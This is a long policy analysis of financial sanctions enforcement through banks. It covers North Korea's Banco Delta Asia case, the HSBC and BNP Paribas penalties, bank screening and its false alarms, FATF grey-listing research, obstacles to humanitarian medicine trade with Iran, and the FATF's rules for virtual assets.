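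Macau's government took control of Banco Delta Asia and froze about $25 million linked to North Korea. The bank closed the accounts of some 50 customers, including 20 North Korean banks and 11 trading companies. Within six months, all its American correspondents had dropped it, as had banks in Europe and Asia. FinCEN's final rule, *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations*, banned American correspondent accounts that, according to the bank, no longer existed. FinCEN still saw a purpose in the rule because the bank might reach the American financial system through "nested" accounts, which are accounts at other foreign banks that have American correspondents.

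The damage to North Korea went well beyond the $25 million. Brad Babson, a retired World Bank expert, told the International Herald Tribune that the country's leaders had kept much of their foreign exchange business at this one bank, so losing it disrupted their whole transfer system. Other banks then cut their ties too, some two dozen according to press reports cited by Stuart Levey, the Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence. Daedong Credit Bank in Pyongyang could no longer make electronic transfers and sent couriers with as much as $2.6 million in cash, as Greenlees (2007) reported in *Daedong fights U.S.-imposed sanctions on North Korea banks*.

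American officials described these decisions as voluntary. The Washington Times (2007) quoted Levey as saying that financial institutions "go way beyond what they're required to do". In March 2007, Levey credited banks with "independent determinations" about North Korea (*Prepared Remarks of Stuart Levey Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence*).

The Treasury asked foreign banks to drop North Korean customers, though no law obliged a bank in Singapore or Hanoi to do so. After the finding, FinCEN issued an advisory that encouraged banks worldwide to take precautions, and Treasury officials toured China, Hong Kong, Macau, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam to persuade them. The Jerusalem Post's *US targets business with North Korea* reports Levey's argument that the line between the country's licit and illicit money was nearly invisible. Because the Treasury had just ruined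 Banco Delta Asia, bankers would probably have taken its request as more than advice.

North Korea boycotted talks on its nuclear programme for more than a year and returned only when Washington agreed to discuss Banco Delta Asia separately. In March 2007 the two governments reached an understanding to move the frozen money to an account at the Bank of China in Beijing. According to *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds Frozen*, North Korea promised to spend it on humanitarian and educational purposes. The rule against Banco Delta Asia stayed in force.

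### The penalties on HSBC and BNP Paribas

Two later American cases made it harder for large banks to regard Banco Delta Asia as a special case, a tiny institution with unusual customers.

In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion, and it avoided prosecution by accepting an outside monitor and rebuilding its compliance department. It admitted that weak controls had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through its American arm, and that it had processed payments for customers in Iran and other countries under US sanctions. Six years earlier, *Remarks by Under Secretary Stuart Levey on the Treasury's New Security Role* (Levey 2006) had mentioned HSBC among the banks that were limiting their Iranian business. The case showed other banks that a cautious policy at headquarters would not protect them if branches and affiliates ignored it, and that poor controls were an offence in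 themselves.

BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. New York's banking regulator also suspended part of its dollar clearing for a year. Much of the business had been legal in France, but the dollars had passed through New York, so banks could no longer assume that obeying the law at home was enough to avoid US penalties.

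The penalties made risky customers less valuable to banks. If a bank earns $150 on a payment, a one-in-60-million chance of a $9 billion penalty like BNP Paribas's cancels the profit. This calculation exaggerates the danger, since prosecutors punished BNP Paribas for years of deliberate conduct, not for one mistake. But it explains why a compliance officer who refuses a doubtful payment seldom has to justify the decision to management.

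### One payment inside a bank

The invented firm in Kuala Lumpur that buys a $300,000 machine tool for a North Korean missile factory shows what the compliance department actually does. Its payment to the Spanish manufacturer goes through six steps:

1. **Customer check.** When the firm opened its account, the bank recorded its directors, owners, line of business and expected payments. The papers show one local owner and a trade in car parts.
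2. **Name screening.** Software compares every name in the payment message with sanctions lists and allows for different spellings. Neither the firm nor the manufacturer is on a list, and the message does not mention the missile factory.
3. **Country score.** The program finds Malaysia and Spain, but not North Korea.
4. **Alert.** A second program compares the payment with the firm's history. The firm usually pays about $20,000 at a time, so the larger sum triggers an alert.
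5. **Human review.** An analyst looks at the account and asks for an explanation. The firm sends the invoice and writes that it is opening a repair workshop.
6. **Report or refusal.** The analyst can clear the payment or pass it to a senior colleague. If the bank suspects a crime, it reports the payment to the national financial intelligence unit and may not tell the customer. It can also refuse the payment or close the account.

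Most analysts would probably clear this payment. *The Financing of Nuclear and Other Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation* (Brewer, 2018) reproduces a ranking of warning signs by Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London. An unidentified end-user is among the strongest signs, and being a small trading company is a moderate one. Because the firm has named itself as the end-user, the analyst sees only moderate signs, which thousands of honest traders also show.

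The Spanish bank and any correspondent in between repeat the screening with less information, since they have never dealt with the buyer. How much a bank can check also depends on the form of payment. With a letter of credit, it pays the seller against shipping documents that its staff can inspect, whereas an ordinary transfer shows them little more than names and an amount. More than half of the FATF's 2008 case studies involved letters of credit, but only a small minority of Project Alpha's did, and none of Project Alpha's North Korean cases used trade finance. Brewer suggests that proliferators may be avoiding trade finance deliberately, although honest traders now use fewer letters of credit too.

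### Why nearly all alerts are false

Brewer compares finding payments that finance weapons programmes to looking for needles in haystacks. In a hypothetical example, a bank handles 10 million payments a year, 20 of which finance such programmes. Its software correctly flags 80 per cent of those 20 and mistakenly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest, so the bank has 16 real cases to find among about 50,000 false alarms.

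The software therefore catches 16 bad payments and raises about 50,000 false alarms, so the chance that an alert is genuine is about 0.03 per cent. In general, that chance is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of payments that are bad, *s* is the share of bad payments flagged and *f* is the share of innocent payments flagged.

| Invented software | Bad payments caught | False alarms | Genuine alerts |
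|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 of 20 | 50,000 | 1 in 3,126 |
| Catches every bad payment | 20 of 20 | 50,000 | 1 in 2,501 |
| Makes a tenth as many mistakes | 16 of 20 | 5,000 | 1 in 314 |

Even screening software that caught every illicit payment would hardly raise the odds that a flagged payment is illicit, because legitimate payments outnumber illicit ones by half a million to one. Reducing false alarms helps more, but a bank that does this by requiring closer name matches may miss a listed person whose name has several spellings.

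Reviewing the 50,000 alerts at ten minutes each would keep about five people busy all year. Suppose these analysts correctly dismiss 99 per cent of the false alarms and recognise 12 of the 16 bad payments. They then send about 512 reports to the authorities, 12 of them genuine. Eight of the 20 bad payments go through, four of them because analysts who had seen thousands of false alarms dismissed them as false alarms too.

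A bank's report that proves nothing by itself can still help an investigator who has information the bank lacks. FATF noted in 2025 that investigations of proliferation financing and sanctions evasion often begin with such reports. Governments therefore have reason to tolerate a high error rate, and banks pay for most of the work.

### What screening misses

The FATF's 2025 report groups sanctions evasion into four types: using intermediaries, hiding who owns a company, using cryptocurrency, and exploiting shipping. Except in the simplest cases, the bank sees a genuine payment between companies that no government has put on a sanctions list.

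Brewer describes the network around Pan Systems Pyongyang, a North Korean company with front companies in China, Malaysia and Hong Kong. The front companies dealt with suppliers and banks in several countries, partly for the benefit of North Korea's main arms dealer. Each bank saw only its own customer's part of the network. Brewer's chart also includes Daedong Credit Bank, which had been reduced to sending couriers a decade earlier.

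Proliferators can also separate the order from the payment. Before 2011 the research centre behind Syria's chemical weapons ordered goods through front companies and paid for them through other companies in tax havens, so a bank that checked the payer would not have found the buyer. After the United States and the EU sanctioned many of the front companies, the centre gave cash to Syrian businessmen, who bought the goods for it.

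Shipping companies can act as unofficial banks. Chinpo Shipping, a ship's agent in Singapore, used its Bank of China account to make and receive payments for North Korean shipping companies. Ship's agents routinely pay port fees and suppliers for foreign shipowners, so the transfers were consistent with Chinpo's business. A payment message also would not show whether a ship had changed its name or switched off its tracking signal.

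The goods in a shipment rarely reveal that the buyer is a nuclear or missile programme. Data from the UN's Iran panel suggest that perhaps 10 per cent of shipments to Iran's programmes contained items on the international control lists. Most of the rest were ordinary industrial products. A bank that could identify every listed item would therefore still miss about nine in ten of these shipments, unless something else about them looked suspicious.

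Large banks have the best chance of noticing proliferation financing because they can search years of payments across many countries. But Brewer found very little evidence that banks, except possibly a few big international ones, had built warning signs of proliferation into their checks. Many banks, particularly smaller regional ones, could not recognise proliferation financing, and most regulators did not require banks to report it. This gives procurement agents a reason to choose small banks and limits what stricter American enforcement against global banks can achieve.

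Some banks also help their customers hide. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia*, the bank's practices included suppressing senders' names and locations and routing transfers through third parties. When the sending bank removes a name, a correspondent bank in New York cannot screen it.

### Market enforcement

Banco Delta Asia lost its business before any ban took effect. The political scientist Julia Morse believes FATF listings affect whole countries in a similar way. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she describes this as market enforcement, in which banks and investors treat the FATF's published list as information about risk and move money elsewhere. According to UCLA's summary of her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, banks in the listed country then lobby their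 own government for better laws.

Morse's theory requires that markets trust the FATF's judgement and that the listed country compete for foreign capital. North Korea does not meet the second condition, and American sanctions keep Iran from meeting it fully. The theory therefore applies best to countries such as Bosnia and Herzegovina or Namibia, which are of less concern for nuclear proliferation.

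Part of her evidence is the spread of laws against terrorist financing, which listed countries adopted in larger numbers. She also used quarterly data for 2010 to 2015 on what each country's borrowers owed to foreign banks. Her model compared each country before and after listing and adjusted for factors such as growth and inflation. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent in this debt.

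Morse's estimate of a 14 per cent fall depends on a small sample. Only ten of the 47 listed countries remained in the model because the others lacked data for the adjustments. Without the adjustments, the model can include all 47, along with 88 countries that were never listed, and the fall shrinks to less than 3 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer methods that allow for different listing dates also show no clear effect, but their margin of error runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter. Morse's figure lies well inside that range, so the later results cast doubt on her estimate without refuting it.

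Other researchers have studied the grey list. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used the timing of listings in a 2021 study and found that foreign direct investment fell after countries were listed, though the effect varied greatly between countries. In a 2016 study of monthly payment messages, Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) cite both results in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a review of the evidence for the Inter-American Development Bank.

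Lagarda and Verastegui also made their own estimates in two ways. First, they used machine learning to select, from a large set of economic variables, those that might otherwise explain a change in capital flows, and then compared flows around the listing with the model's predictions. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Second, they looked for a sudden break at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows changed less, and less consistently.

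The second test is useful because the FATF lists countries with weak controls, which might lose investment even without being listed. Weak controls do not suddenly worsen on the day of a plenary, so a sharp break then points to the listing itself. Other bad news in the same weeks could still distort the result for an individual country. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after delisting, probably because a correspondent relationship takes longer to rebuild than to end.

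Grey-listing probably reduces inflows in open developing economies, but the size of the effect is uncertain. These studies cannot give a comparable estimate for Iran and North Korea, the two countries under countermeasures, because the FATF has listed both continuously since before or shortly after the data begin, and UN and American sanctions affected both over the same period. As Lagarda and Verastegui point out, lower inflows also do not mean less money laundering.

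### Objections to enforcement by banks

Banco Delta Asia had no hearing before its depositors fled. The law also allows the Treasury to show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the bank. Banco Delta Asia petitioned FinCEN in 2007 and 2010 and sued in 2013. *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL* (2020) cancelled the finding as part of a settlement, almost 15 years after FinCEN published it.

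The Treasury can answer that the withdrawal did not clear the bank. FinCEN still considered the bank's controls inadequate in 2019, and it reserved the right to start again. A bank that reforms can also have a finding withdrawn much faster. The Treasury made the same kind of finding against two Latvian banks in April 2005, and American banks stopped doing business with both. It withdrew the finding against one, Multibanka, after 15 months because the bank and the Latvian authorities had corrected the problems.

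Neither reply helps a bank that loses a third of its deposits in six days. Showing the bank the unclassified evidence before publication would be fairer, but it would give suspect customers time to empty their accounts. In the settlement, FinCEN promised to publish such material for comment if it proposes a new rule against Banco Delta Asia. A company whose bank closes its account has even less protection. The bank often gives no reason, and if it has reported a suspicion, it is not allowed to tell the company.

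Critics also object that banks refuse too much business. Bankers use the term "de-risking" for ending a whole class of business instead of judging each case. Roger Barrett, who advised companies trading with North Korea, complained to the International Herald Tribune that the campaign had "bullied and coerced" banks and damaged legitimate business. The head of a foreign-run bank in Pyongyang argued in *Shutdown* that lawful trade suffered while crime went underground.

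Levey replied that nobody could reliably tell the two kinds of North Korean business apart. If he was right, a bank acts sensibly when it refuses both. But the bank gives up only a small fee, while the customer may lose its livelihood, and the bank has no reason to consider that loss. Trade in food and medicine can suffer in the same way. Refusal also deprives investigators of information, since Daedong's couriers left no record at a correspondent bank.

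Morris, Howell and de Koker (2024) write in *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* that their findings should provide "some comfort" to those worried about unintended harm from the FATF's lists, but that researchers need to do more work on causation and on individual countries. Their study does not cover banks' compliance costs, which fall hardest on small banks. A global bank can spread the price of software and specialists over millions of payments, whereas a small bank may buy only a name-matching program and close the accounts it does not understand.

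### FATF standards or American penalties

The dates suggest that American pressure came before FATF action. Banks began cutting ties with North Korea in 2005, more than five years before the FATF called for countermeasures against it. UBS cut off all dealings with Iran in 2006, and HSBC and Credit Suisse reduced theirs. The FATF did not publicly warn about Iran until October 2007. The banks called these business decisions, but American officials were already pressing the case against Iran.

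Macau offers a more direct comparison. The IMF found serious gaps in its bank supervision in 2002, and in 2003 the government drafted a law based on the FATF's Recommendations but failed to pass it. The legislature adopted new laws on money laundering and terrorism in April 2006, seven months after the American finding. The reform was based on the FATF's standards, but the threat to Macau's banks very probably made it urgent.

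HSBC and BNP Paribas paid penalties for breaking American law, and no bank has ever paid a fine to the FATF. FinCEN continues to use Section 311. Its most recent rule under that section, *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), bars American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the Cambodian group.

The FATF's effect is easiest to distinguish from that of US sanctions in countries that Washington has not threatened. If grey-listing reduces inflows to such a country, fear of breaching US sanctions cannot be the main reason. Even there, a bank may react partly because its regulator reads the same list and could later ask why the bank ignored it. Zerden (2022), reviewing Morse's book, notes that FATF lists also spare the United States the political difficulty of publishing such lists alone.

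The FATF's standards probably affect a bank's daily work more than its lists do. The FATF requires customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transaction reports, and without them most banks would be slower to find the customers that the US government wanted them to drop. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, publishes a questionnaire that banks use to check their correspondent banks. In a version with 107 questions, nine mentioned the FATF, but none concerned its lists.

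American penalties gave banks a strong motive to use these procedures against Iran and North Korea, but only if they needed dollars. A bank that settles in roubles, as MRB Bank in South Ossetia reportedly did for North Korea, has much less to lose if it is cut off from dollar clearing in New York.

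## Humanitarian trade with Iran

American and UN sanctions allow the sale of food and medicine to Iran. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) has issued general licences, which are standing permissions that exporters can use without applying. Many sales still fail because a bank or another company the exporter needs is afraid of secondary sanctions, the US penalties on foreign firms for dealings outside US jurisdiction.

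### One shipment of medicine

Suppose a German manufacturer agrees to sell €500,000 worth of a leukaemia drug to an importer in Tehran. The importer gets a permit from Iran's drug regulator and uses it to buy foreign currency at a subsidised rate. The sale is legal as long as no sanctioned person or organisation takes part.

A manufacturer's lawyers may still block a humanitarian sale. In March 2019 a European company told an Iranian charity that it would no longer supply foam dressings for people with epidermolysis bullosa, a genetic disease that blisters the skin and affects more than 800 Iranians. According to Human Rights Watch's *Maximum Pressure* (2019), the company wrote that its decision also covered business "under any form of exemptions to the US economic sanctions".

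If the manufacturer is willing, the importer needs an Iranian bank that foreign banks will deal with. In November 2018 the United States sanctioned many of the larger ones. They included the bank that had until recently handled most payments for Iran's humanitarian imports, according to *Fresh sanctions on Iran are already choking off medicine imports, economists say* (Cunningham, Washington Post, 2018). The manufacturer's bank must also find out who owns the importer, which is hard to trace in Iran. Even a payment for medicine breaks US law if a sanctioned body such as the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps indirectly controls the buyer.

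Problems with insurance and transport can also hinder the delivery of medicine to Iran. *Mitigating Humanitarian Impact in a Complex Sanctions Environment* (Brockmann and Preble, 2021), a study for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, describes how insurers and reinsurers reduced their exposure to Iran along with the banks. In October 2026, the Malayalam-language Indian newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported an allegation that the Indian government, fearing US sanctions, had for more than two and a half months refused to let Iranian aircraft collect urgently needed medicine.

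Payment is usually the hardest part. The Norwegian Refugee Council, which helps Afghan refugees in Iran, needed a Norwegian bank to send its donors' money and an intermediary bank to pass it on, because no Norwegian bank dealt directly with an Iranian one. By September 2019 it had spent hundreds of thousands of euros on legal advice to show banks that the transfers were lawful, but still no bank would make them. Another bank refused to pay for pharmaceutical raw materials from a third country, saying they "are not a medicine". Human Rights Watch points out that OFAC's guidance allowed such payments.

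An importer whose bank payment fails can turn to hawala, an informal network of brokers who settle debts among themselves on trust. Hawala costs more and takes longer than a bank transfer, and it is hard to reconcile with Iran's own rules on medicine imports. Banks that refuse lawful payments push customers toward the unlicensed money transfer businesses that the FATF's action plan for Iran is meant to curb.

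### Why a bank refuses

The FATF recommends a risk-based approach, in which a bank judges each customer and payment. Banks have largely replaced this with a "zero-risk" approach to Iran, according to *The Humanitarian Gap in the Global Sanctions Regime* (Mallard, Sabet and Sun, 2020), which draws on about 80 interviews with compliance officers, sanctions specialists and regulators. *Why all sanctions regimes, including Iran, should include ‘humanitarian harm’ assessments*, published by the think tank Friends of Europe, also reports that many banks ban all Iranian trade, including exempt goods.

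This makes sense for the bank. If it charges 0.5 per cent on the leukaemia shipment, it earns €2,500. A lawyer's opinion on who owns the Tehran importer could easily cost more, so the bank might lose money on the payment even if no regulator looked at it. It also risks a fine like those imposed on HSBC and BNP Paribas. The legal costs would be a smaller share of a larger shipment's value, but buyers of drugs for rare diseases seldom need large shipments.

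Mallard and colleagues give further reasons why banks avoid Iranian business. Some banks promised in their settlements with American prosecutors not to deal with sanctioned countries at all. American employees are personally liable under US law even if they work in Frankfurt or Singapore. Some interviewees said that merely raising the question of Iranian business could persuade a manager to stay out of it.

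A bank that refuses a payment, by contrast, risks almost nothing. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, but Brockmann and Preble write that the EU has not enforced it. A British sanctions lawyer told Human Rights Watch that banks resisted every Iranian transaction, whether or not it was exempt from sanctions, and that threatening to sue often got the payment through. If that experience is typical, banks refuse many payments they know to be legal because customers rarely challenge the refusals.

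### Trade figures and shortages

Imports made up about 30 per cent of the value of Iran's medicine market in 2018, although Iranian officials say the country produces 97 per cent of the medicine it consumes. About a third of the medicines made in Iran also depend on imported materials. Many of the imported drugs treat cancer and rare diseases, so a payment problem can leave pharmacies without a particular leukaemia drug even when they have plenty of painkillers.

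According to Brockmann and Preble, EU exports of medical goods to Iran kept growing after sanctions were tightened in 2012. The growth lasted until 2016, when exports began to fall although the nuclear deal was in force. They attribute the decline to earlier US penalties and uncertainty about the US presidential election. The election fits a decline in 2017 better than one in 2016, because the vote was not held until November 2016.

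Human Rights Watch found that the EU exported about $807 million worth of medicine and $150 million worth of medical supplies to Iran in 2018. Each figure was some $40 million lower than in the previous two years, a fall of roughly 5 per cent for medicine and 21 per cent for supplies. These figures provide little evidence about the impact of the renewed American sanctions, which took full effect only that November. Importers also have six to nine months to bring in goods after receiving the currency, so many of the 2018 deliveries came from earlier orders.

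Shortages can also occur without a fall in export values. The Iran trade analyst Esfandyar Batmanghelidj calculated that Iran pays considerably more for European medical goods than comparable countries such as Pakistan. If middlemen and payment problems raise prices, the value of trade can hold steady while the quantity of goods falls. This may be one reason why researchers found shortages of drugs for cancer and haemophilia before the nuclear deal, while exports were still growing.

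The evidence from patients is more direct but covers fewer people. Iranian researchers surveyed 242 people with epilepsy about the period from August 2018 to February 2019. Of those who used imported drugs, 72 per cent reported significant difficulty in getting them, compared with 30 per cent of those who used Iranian ones. The survey does not show why imported drugs were harder to get, since a fall in the currency also affects them most. In May 2019 MAHAK, a charity that treats children with cancer, lacked three chemotherapy drugs that the World Health Organization considers essential.

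Human Rights Watch interviewed 27 people, most of them medical staff, traders, lawyers and policy experts. Iran did not answer the organization's request to visit, and none of the 27 companies it contacted provided any information. The interviews can show how a refusal happens, but not how many patients go without treatment as a result. Human Rights Watch found no acute nationwide lack of medicine at the time.

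Iran's own policies made matters worse. In 2018 the government let importers of priority goods buy dollars for 42,000 rials each. By August 2019 a dollar cost about 116,000 rials on the open market, so anyone who resold subsidised dollars could nearly triple their money. Iranian media reported that well-connected businesspeople had misused the scheme, which allocated $3.2 billion to medical and pharmaceutical companies in a year. The government also excluded much hospital equipment from the subsidy and planned to raise health spending by far less than the expected inflation of 37 per cent.

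Sanctions and mismanagement also worsen each other. American sanctions cut Iran's oil income, which weakened the rial. The weaker rial made it more tempting to abuse the subsidised exchange rate. Brockmann and Preble say that isolating the effects of individual sanctions is difficult and perhaps impossible. The evidence supports the claim that blocked payments contributed to shortages, but it does not support any particular estimate of the percentage they caused.

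### American licences

General licences were the simplest way to permit humanitarian trade, but some vaccines, medical devices and other goods with possible military uses required a specific licence. Between October 2014 and September 2016, OFAC granted 28 of 108 applications for medicine and 499 of 1,246 for medical equipment. Mallard and colleagues write that an application could take more than a year, and that companies exporting from outside the United States could not apply until late 2019. Until then, European exporters had no US licence to show banks that were nervous about the trade.

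Licences could also suddenly lose their value when new sanctions were imposed. In September 2019 the United States put Iran's central bank, which importers relied on for foreign currency, under counterterrorism sanctions. The British House of Commons Library's *Coronavirus* notes that the sanctions on Iranian banks, including the central bank, had blocked payment channels for medical supplies. In February 2020, five months after the central bank was sanctioned, OFAC issued a licence that Crisis Group, a think tank that studies conflicts, says covered certain humanitarian transactions involving the bank.

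### The Swiss channel

The Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement was meant to reassure banks by involving OFAC in advance. The Swiss government's *Payment mechanism for humanitarian supplies to Iran to take effect* (2020) describes the arrangement as a secure way for Swiss-based sellers of food, medicine and medical equipment to receive payment through a Swiss bank. Exporters and banks gathered information about their Iranian partners and sent it to the Swiss economics ministry, which checked it and passed it to the US Treasury.

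In a trial on 27 January 2020, the Geneva bank BCP financed a shipment of cancer and transplant drugs from Novartis worth 2.4 million Swiss francs, according to the law firm MME (2020). The U.S. and Swiss governments completed the arrangement a month later (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *United States and Switzerland Finalize the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement*, 2020). The first regular transaction followed in July. The head of the Iran-Switzerland chamber of commerce said in Iran News' *SHTA Continues Activities Despite New Banking Sanctions* that the channel had carried three consignments by the autumn.

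Only companies based in Switzerland could use the channel, and they had to give a foreign government details of their business. Mallard and colleagues thought that OFAC could not practically check every transaction of this kind worldwide, especially since its rules required monthly bank statements and information about the customers' customers. Those checks made the channel acceptable to Washington and the bank, but also kept it small.

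### INSTEX

In January 2019, Britain, France and Germany founded the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), a state-owned company meant to avoid cross-border payments. It would match European debts to Iran with Iranian debts to Europe.

Suppose a firm in Hamburg owes €500,000 to an Iranian pistachio grower, and an importer in Tehran owes the same sum to the German manufacturer of a leukaemia drug. INSTEX tells the Hamburg firm to pay the manufacturer, and a sister company in Iran arranges for the importer to pay the grower. Both sellers are paid without any money moving between Germany and Iran.

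The design removed one obstacle but created others. The manufacturer's bank would now have to check the pistachio deal as well, because the money came from that deal. Iran's central bank, which was under American sanctions, had helped to set up the sister company. Matching also requires roughly balanced trade. If Europe sells Iran €800 million of goods and buys €200 million, INSTEX can match only €200 million. Once Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, it had a large trade surplus with Iran and no agreed way to settle the unmatched amount.

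INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of blood treatment medicine worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Its ten government shareholders announced its liquidation three years later. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) accuses Iran of obstructing the company for political reasons. The Associated Press's *Europe dissolves Iran trade system that never took off* (2023) reports the same governments' statement that Iran approved that one deal and blocked the later ones.

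Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, written by a co-author of the first public proposal for such a company, puts most of the blame on Europe. European governments invested little, left junior officials in charge at first and never gave INSTEX the euros it needed to cover the trade imbalance. INSTEX's managers began seeking a French banking licence in 2021, but the effort stopped early in 2022. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the matter, but they are compatible. Iran's refusals prevented a second transaction, and the lack of euros would have kept INSTEX small even if Iran had cooperated fully.

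### Humanitarian exemptions

In December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which lets the UN, aid agencies and their partners provide money and goods for humanitarian assistance or basic human needs without breaching the Council's asset freezes. It also covers later freezes unless the Council decides otherwise, so it probably applies to the freezes on Iran that returned through snapback. Switzerland added matching exemptions to its UN-based sanctions rules in 2023 and later extended them to rules based on EU sanctions, including those on Iran.

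In June 2026, the FATF updated Recommendation 6, its standard on terrorism-related asset freezes, to incorporate the exemption in Resolution 2664 and related resolutions. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, quoted FATF president Elisa de Anda Madrazo as saying that action against terrorism and the delivery of aid "can be upheld in a balanced and effective manner".

But the UN freezes on Iran and North Korea come under Recommendation 7, and the FATF announced no matching change to that recommendation. The older exemptions for a listed person's living costs do little for an aid agency whose payment has to pass through a listed bank. A country that applies Resolution 2664 to the Iranian freeze should not get a lower FATF rating for doing so, because Recommendation 7 is supposed to enforce the Security Council's decisions. A bank's lawyers would still find it easier to approve such a payment if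 the FATF said this explicitly.

The exemption also protects aid organisations more than ordinary trade. A pharmaceutical company that sells to an Iranian importer for profit is not delivering aid on the UN's behalf, yet most of Iran's imported medicine arrives through such sales.

The FATF's 2026 request to handle humanitarian payments to Iran appropriately covers trade in food and medicine as well as aid. It is weaker than the FATF's June request on Myanmar, that aid payments and remittances be "neither disrupted nor discouraged". A bank that refuses every Iranian payment would arguably fail the Myanmar standard if it applied to Iran, but under the Iran wording the bank can claim to have handled the risk appropriately.

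### Since snapback and the war of 2026

In October 2025, a month after UN sanctions returned, a leading figure in Iran's drug industry predicted severe shortages by March, according to Iran International's *Iran faces looming medicine shortages as UN sanctions strain drug supply chains* (2025). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. Ameri's *Iran medicine shortages worsened by war* (2026), written for the German broadcaster DW, reports that the fighting disrupted supply routes and damaged health facilities, and that the pharmacists' association warned that drug makers could run short of aluminium and petrochemicals.

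Money transfers for medicine nearly stopped for one to two months after the war began and stayed slow for several more, according to Mehdi Pirsalehi, the head of Iran's Food and Drug Administration. *In Iran, spiraling health costs force people to delay care* (Babayani, 2026) also reports the central bank governor's claim that the currency allocated for medicine and medical equipment had risen by 30 per cent in five months compared with a year earlier. If both officials are right, the problem was partly in moving money abroad, not just in finding it. Both, however, have reason to deflect blame from their own institutions.

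A parliamentary spokesman said that by August about 43 medicines were in critical shortage and nearly 1,000 pharmaceutical products were in some degree of shortage. He said patients were paying more than 70 per cent of health costs, against an intended 30 per cent. One session of chemotherapy could cost six times the monthly minimum wage. *Trump's sanctions, inflation and a collapsing economy leaves Iran's sick exposed* (Salem, Gharagozlou and Karimi, 2026) describes a kidney patient in Tehran who found her medicine in the seventh pharmacy she tried.

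Blocked payments cannot explain all of this. Associated Press' *Iranians face soaring prices for medicine as the US blockade and sanctions hit hard* (2026) reports that by September an American blockade of Iran's ports was hurting the drug industry. A bank's refusal to pay for a drug matters less if the blockade would stop the shipment anyway. The article also cites Iranian state media reports that smugglers were taking medicine to Afghanistan, Pakistan and Iraq, where it sold for more.

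Switzerland still closely supervises money transfers with Iran. In August 2026 it published a "positive list" under its Iran sanctions rules and, eight days later, new forms for notifying or authorising transfers, according to SECO's *Ordinance on Measures against the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

### Countermeasures or secondary sanctions

The FATF's countermeasures and American secondary sanctions did not always apply at the same time, so their effects can be partly separated.

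| Period | FATF countermeasures | US secondary sanctions | Banks and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2015 | In force | In force | Shortages, although EU medical exports grew |
| June 2016 to May 2018 | Suspended | Largely lifted | Large banks mostly stayed away |
| May 2018 to February 2020 | Mostly suspended | Returned in stages | More banks left |
| From February 2020 | In force | In force | A few payments through the Swiss channel and INSTEX |

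Banks that stopped Iranian business in 2018 appear to have been responding to the United States rather than to the FATF. Between May and November, at least six banks in Germany, Japan, Taiwan and Austria announced that they would stop such business, while the FATF kept its countermeasures suspended. Swissinfo's *Swiss bank to drop Iranian business* (2018) reports that BCP suspended new Iranian transactions after President Trump left the nuclear deal, and that the bank referred to OFAC's timetable for winding down transactions. South Korean banks cut ties within weeks of the American sanctions on Iran's central bank in 2019.

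BCP's return supports the same conclusion. It financed the Swiss trial shipment in January 2020, once Washington had agreed to the arrangement. The channel completed its first regular transaction in July, five months after the FATF had fully restored its countermeasures. American approval was apparently enough to bring a bank back, and the countermeasures did not stop the July payment. The evidence is only a handful of shipments, though, and the FATF never asked governments to ban trade in medicine.

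The FATF's own effect is harder to isolate. Large banks also stayed away between 2016 and 2018, when neither the countermeasures nor most secondary sanctions applied. They may have feared that American sanctions would return, or reacted to Iran's continued place on the blacklist. The most useful comparison would be a period with countermeasures but without American pressure. The closest example, from January to June 2016, lasted five months, which is too short to show the FATF's effect.

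Mallard and colleagues doubted that banks would change their minds soon, even if Iran passed the laws the FATF wanted. Human Rights Watch nevertheless urged Iran to ratify the conventions, because doing so would make it easier for other countries to set up payment channels. Both views are reasonable. Better ownership records and customer checks in Iran would help a foreign bank show that the Revolutionary Guards did not control a medicine importer, and the bank's liability under American law depends on whether they do. Even if Washington lifted its sanctions, the blacklist would still require many banks to make extra checks on the leukaemia shipment, which could cost more than their €2,500 fee.

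## Virtual assets and the travel rule

American pressure on banks has little direct effect on money that never passes through a bank. Cryptocurrencies, which the FATF calls virtual assets, move on a blockchain, a public ledger with identical copies on many computers. The ledger assigns coins to addresses, long strings of characters, and anyone who knows an address's secret key can spend its coins. Anyone can see that one address paid another, but the ledger contains no names.

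Many owners leave their keys with an exchange, a company that buys, sells and stores coins for its customers. An exchange can identify its customers and refuse their transfers, so a government can give it much the same duties as a bank.

### Bank rules for exchanges

In October 2018 the FATF amended Recommendation 15, its standard on new technologies, to cover virtual assets. An interpretive note issued in June 2019 requires governments to license or register exchanges and other virtual asset service providers, supervise them, and make them check customers, report suspicious transactions and apply UN asset freezes.

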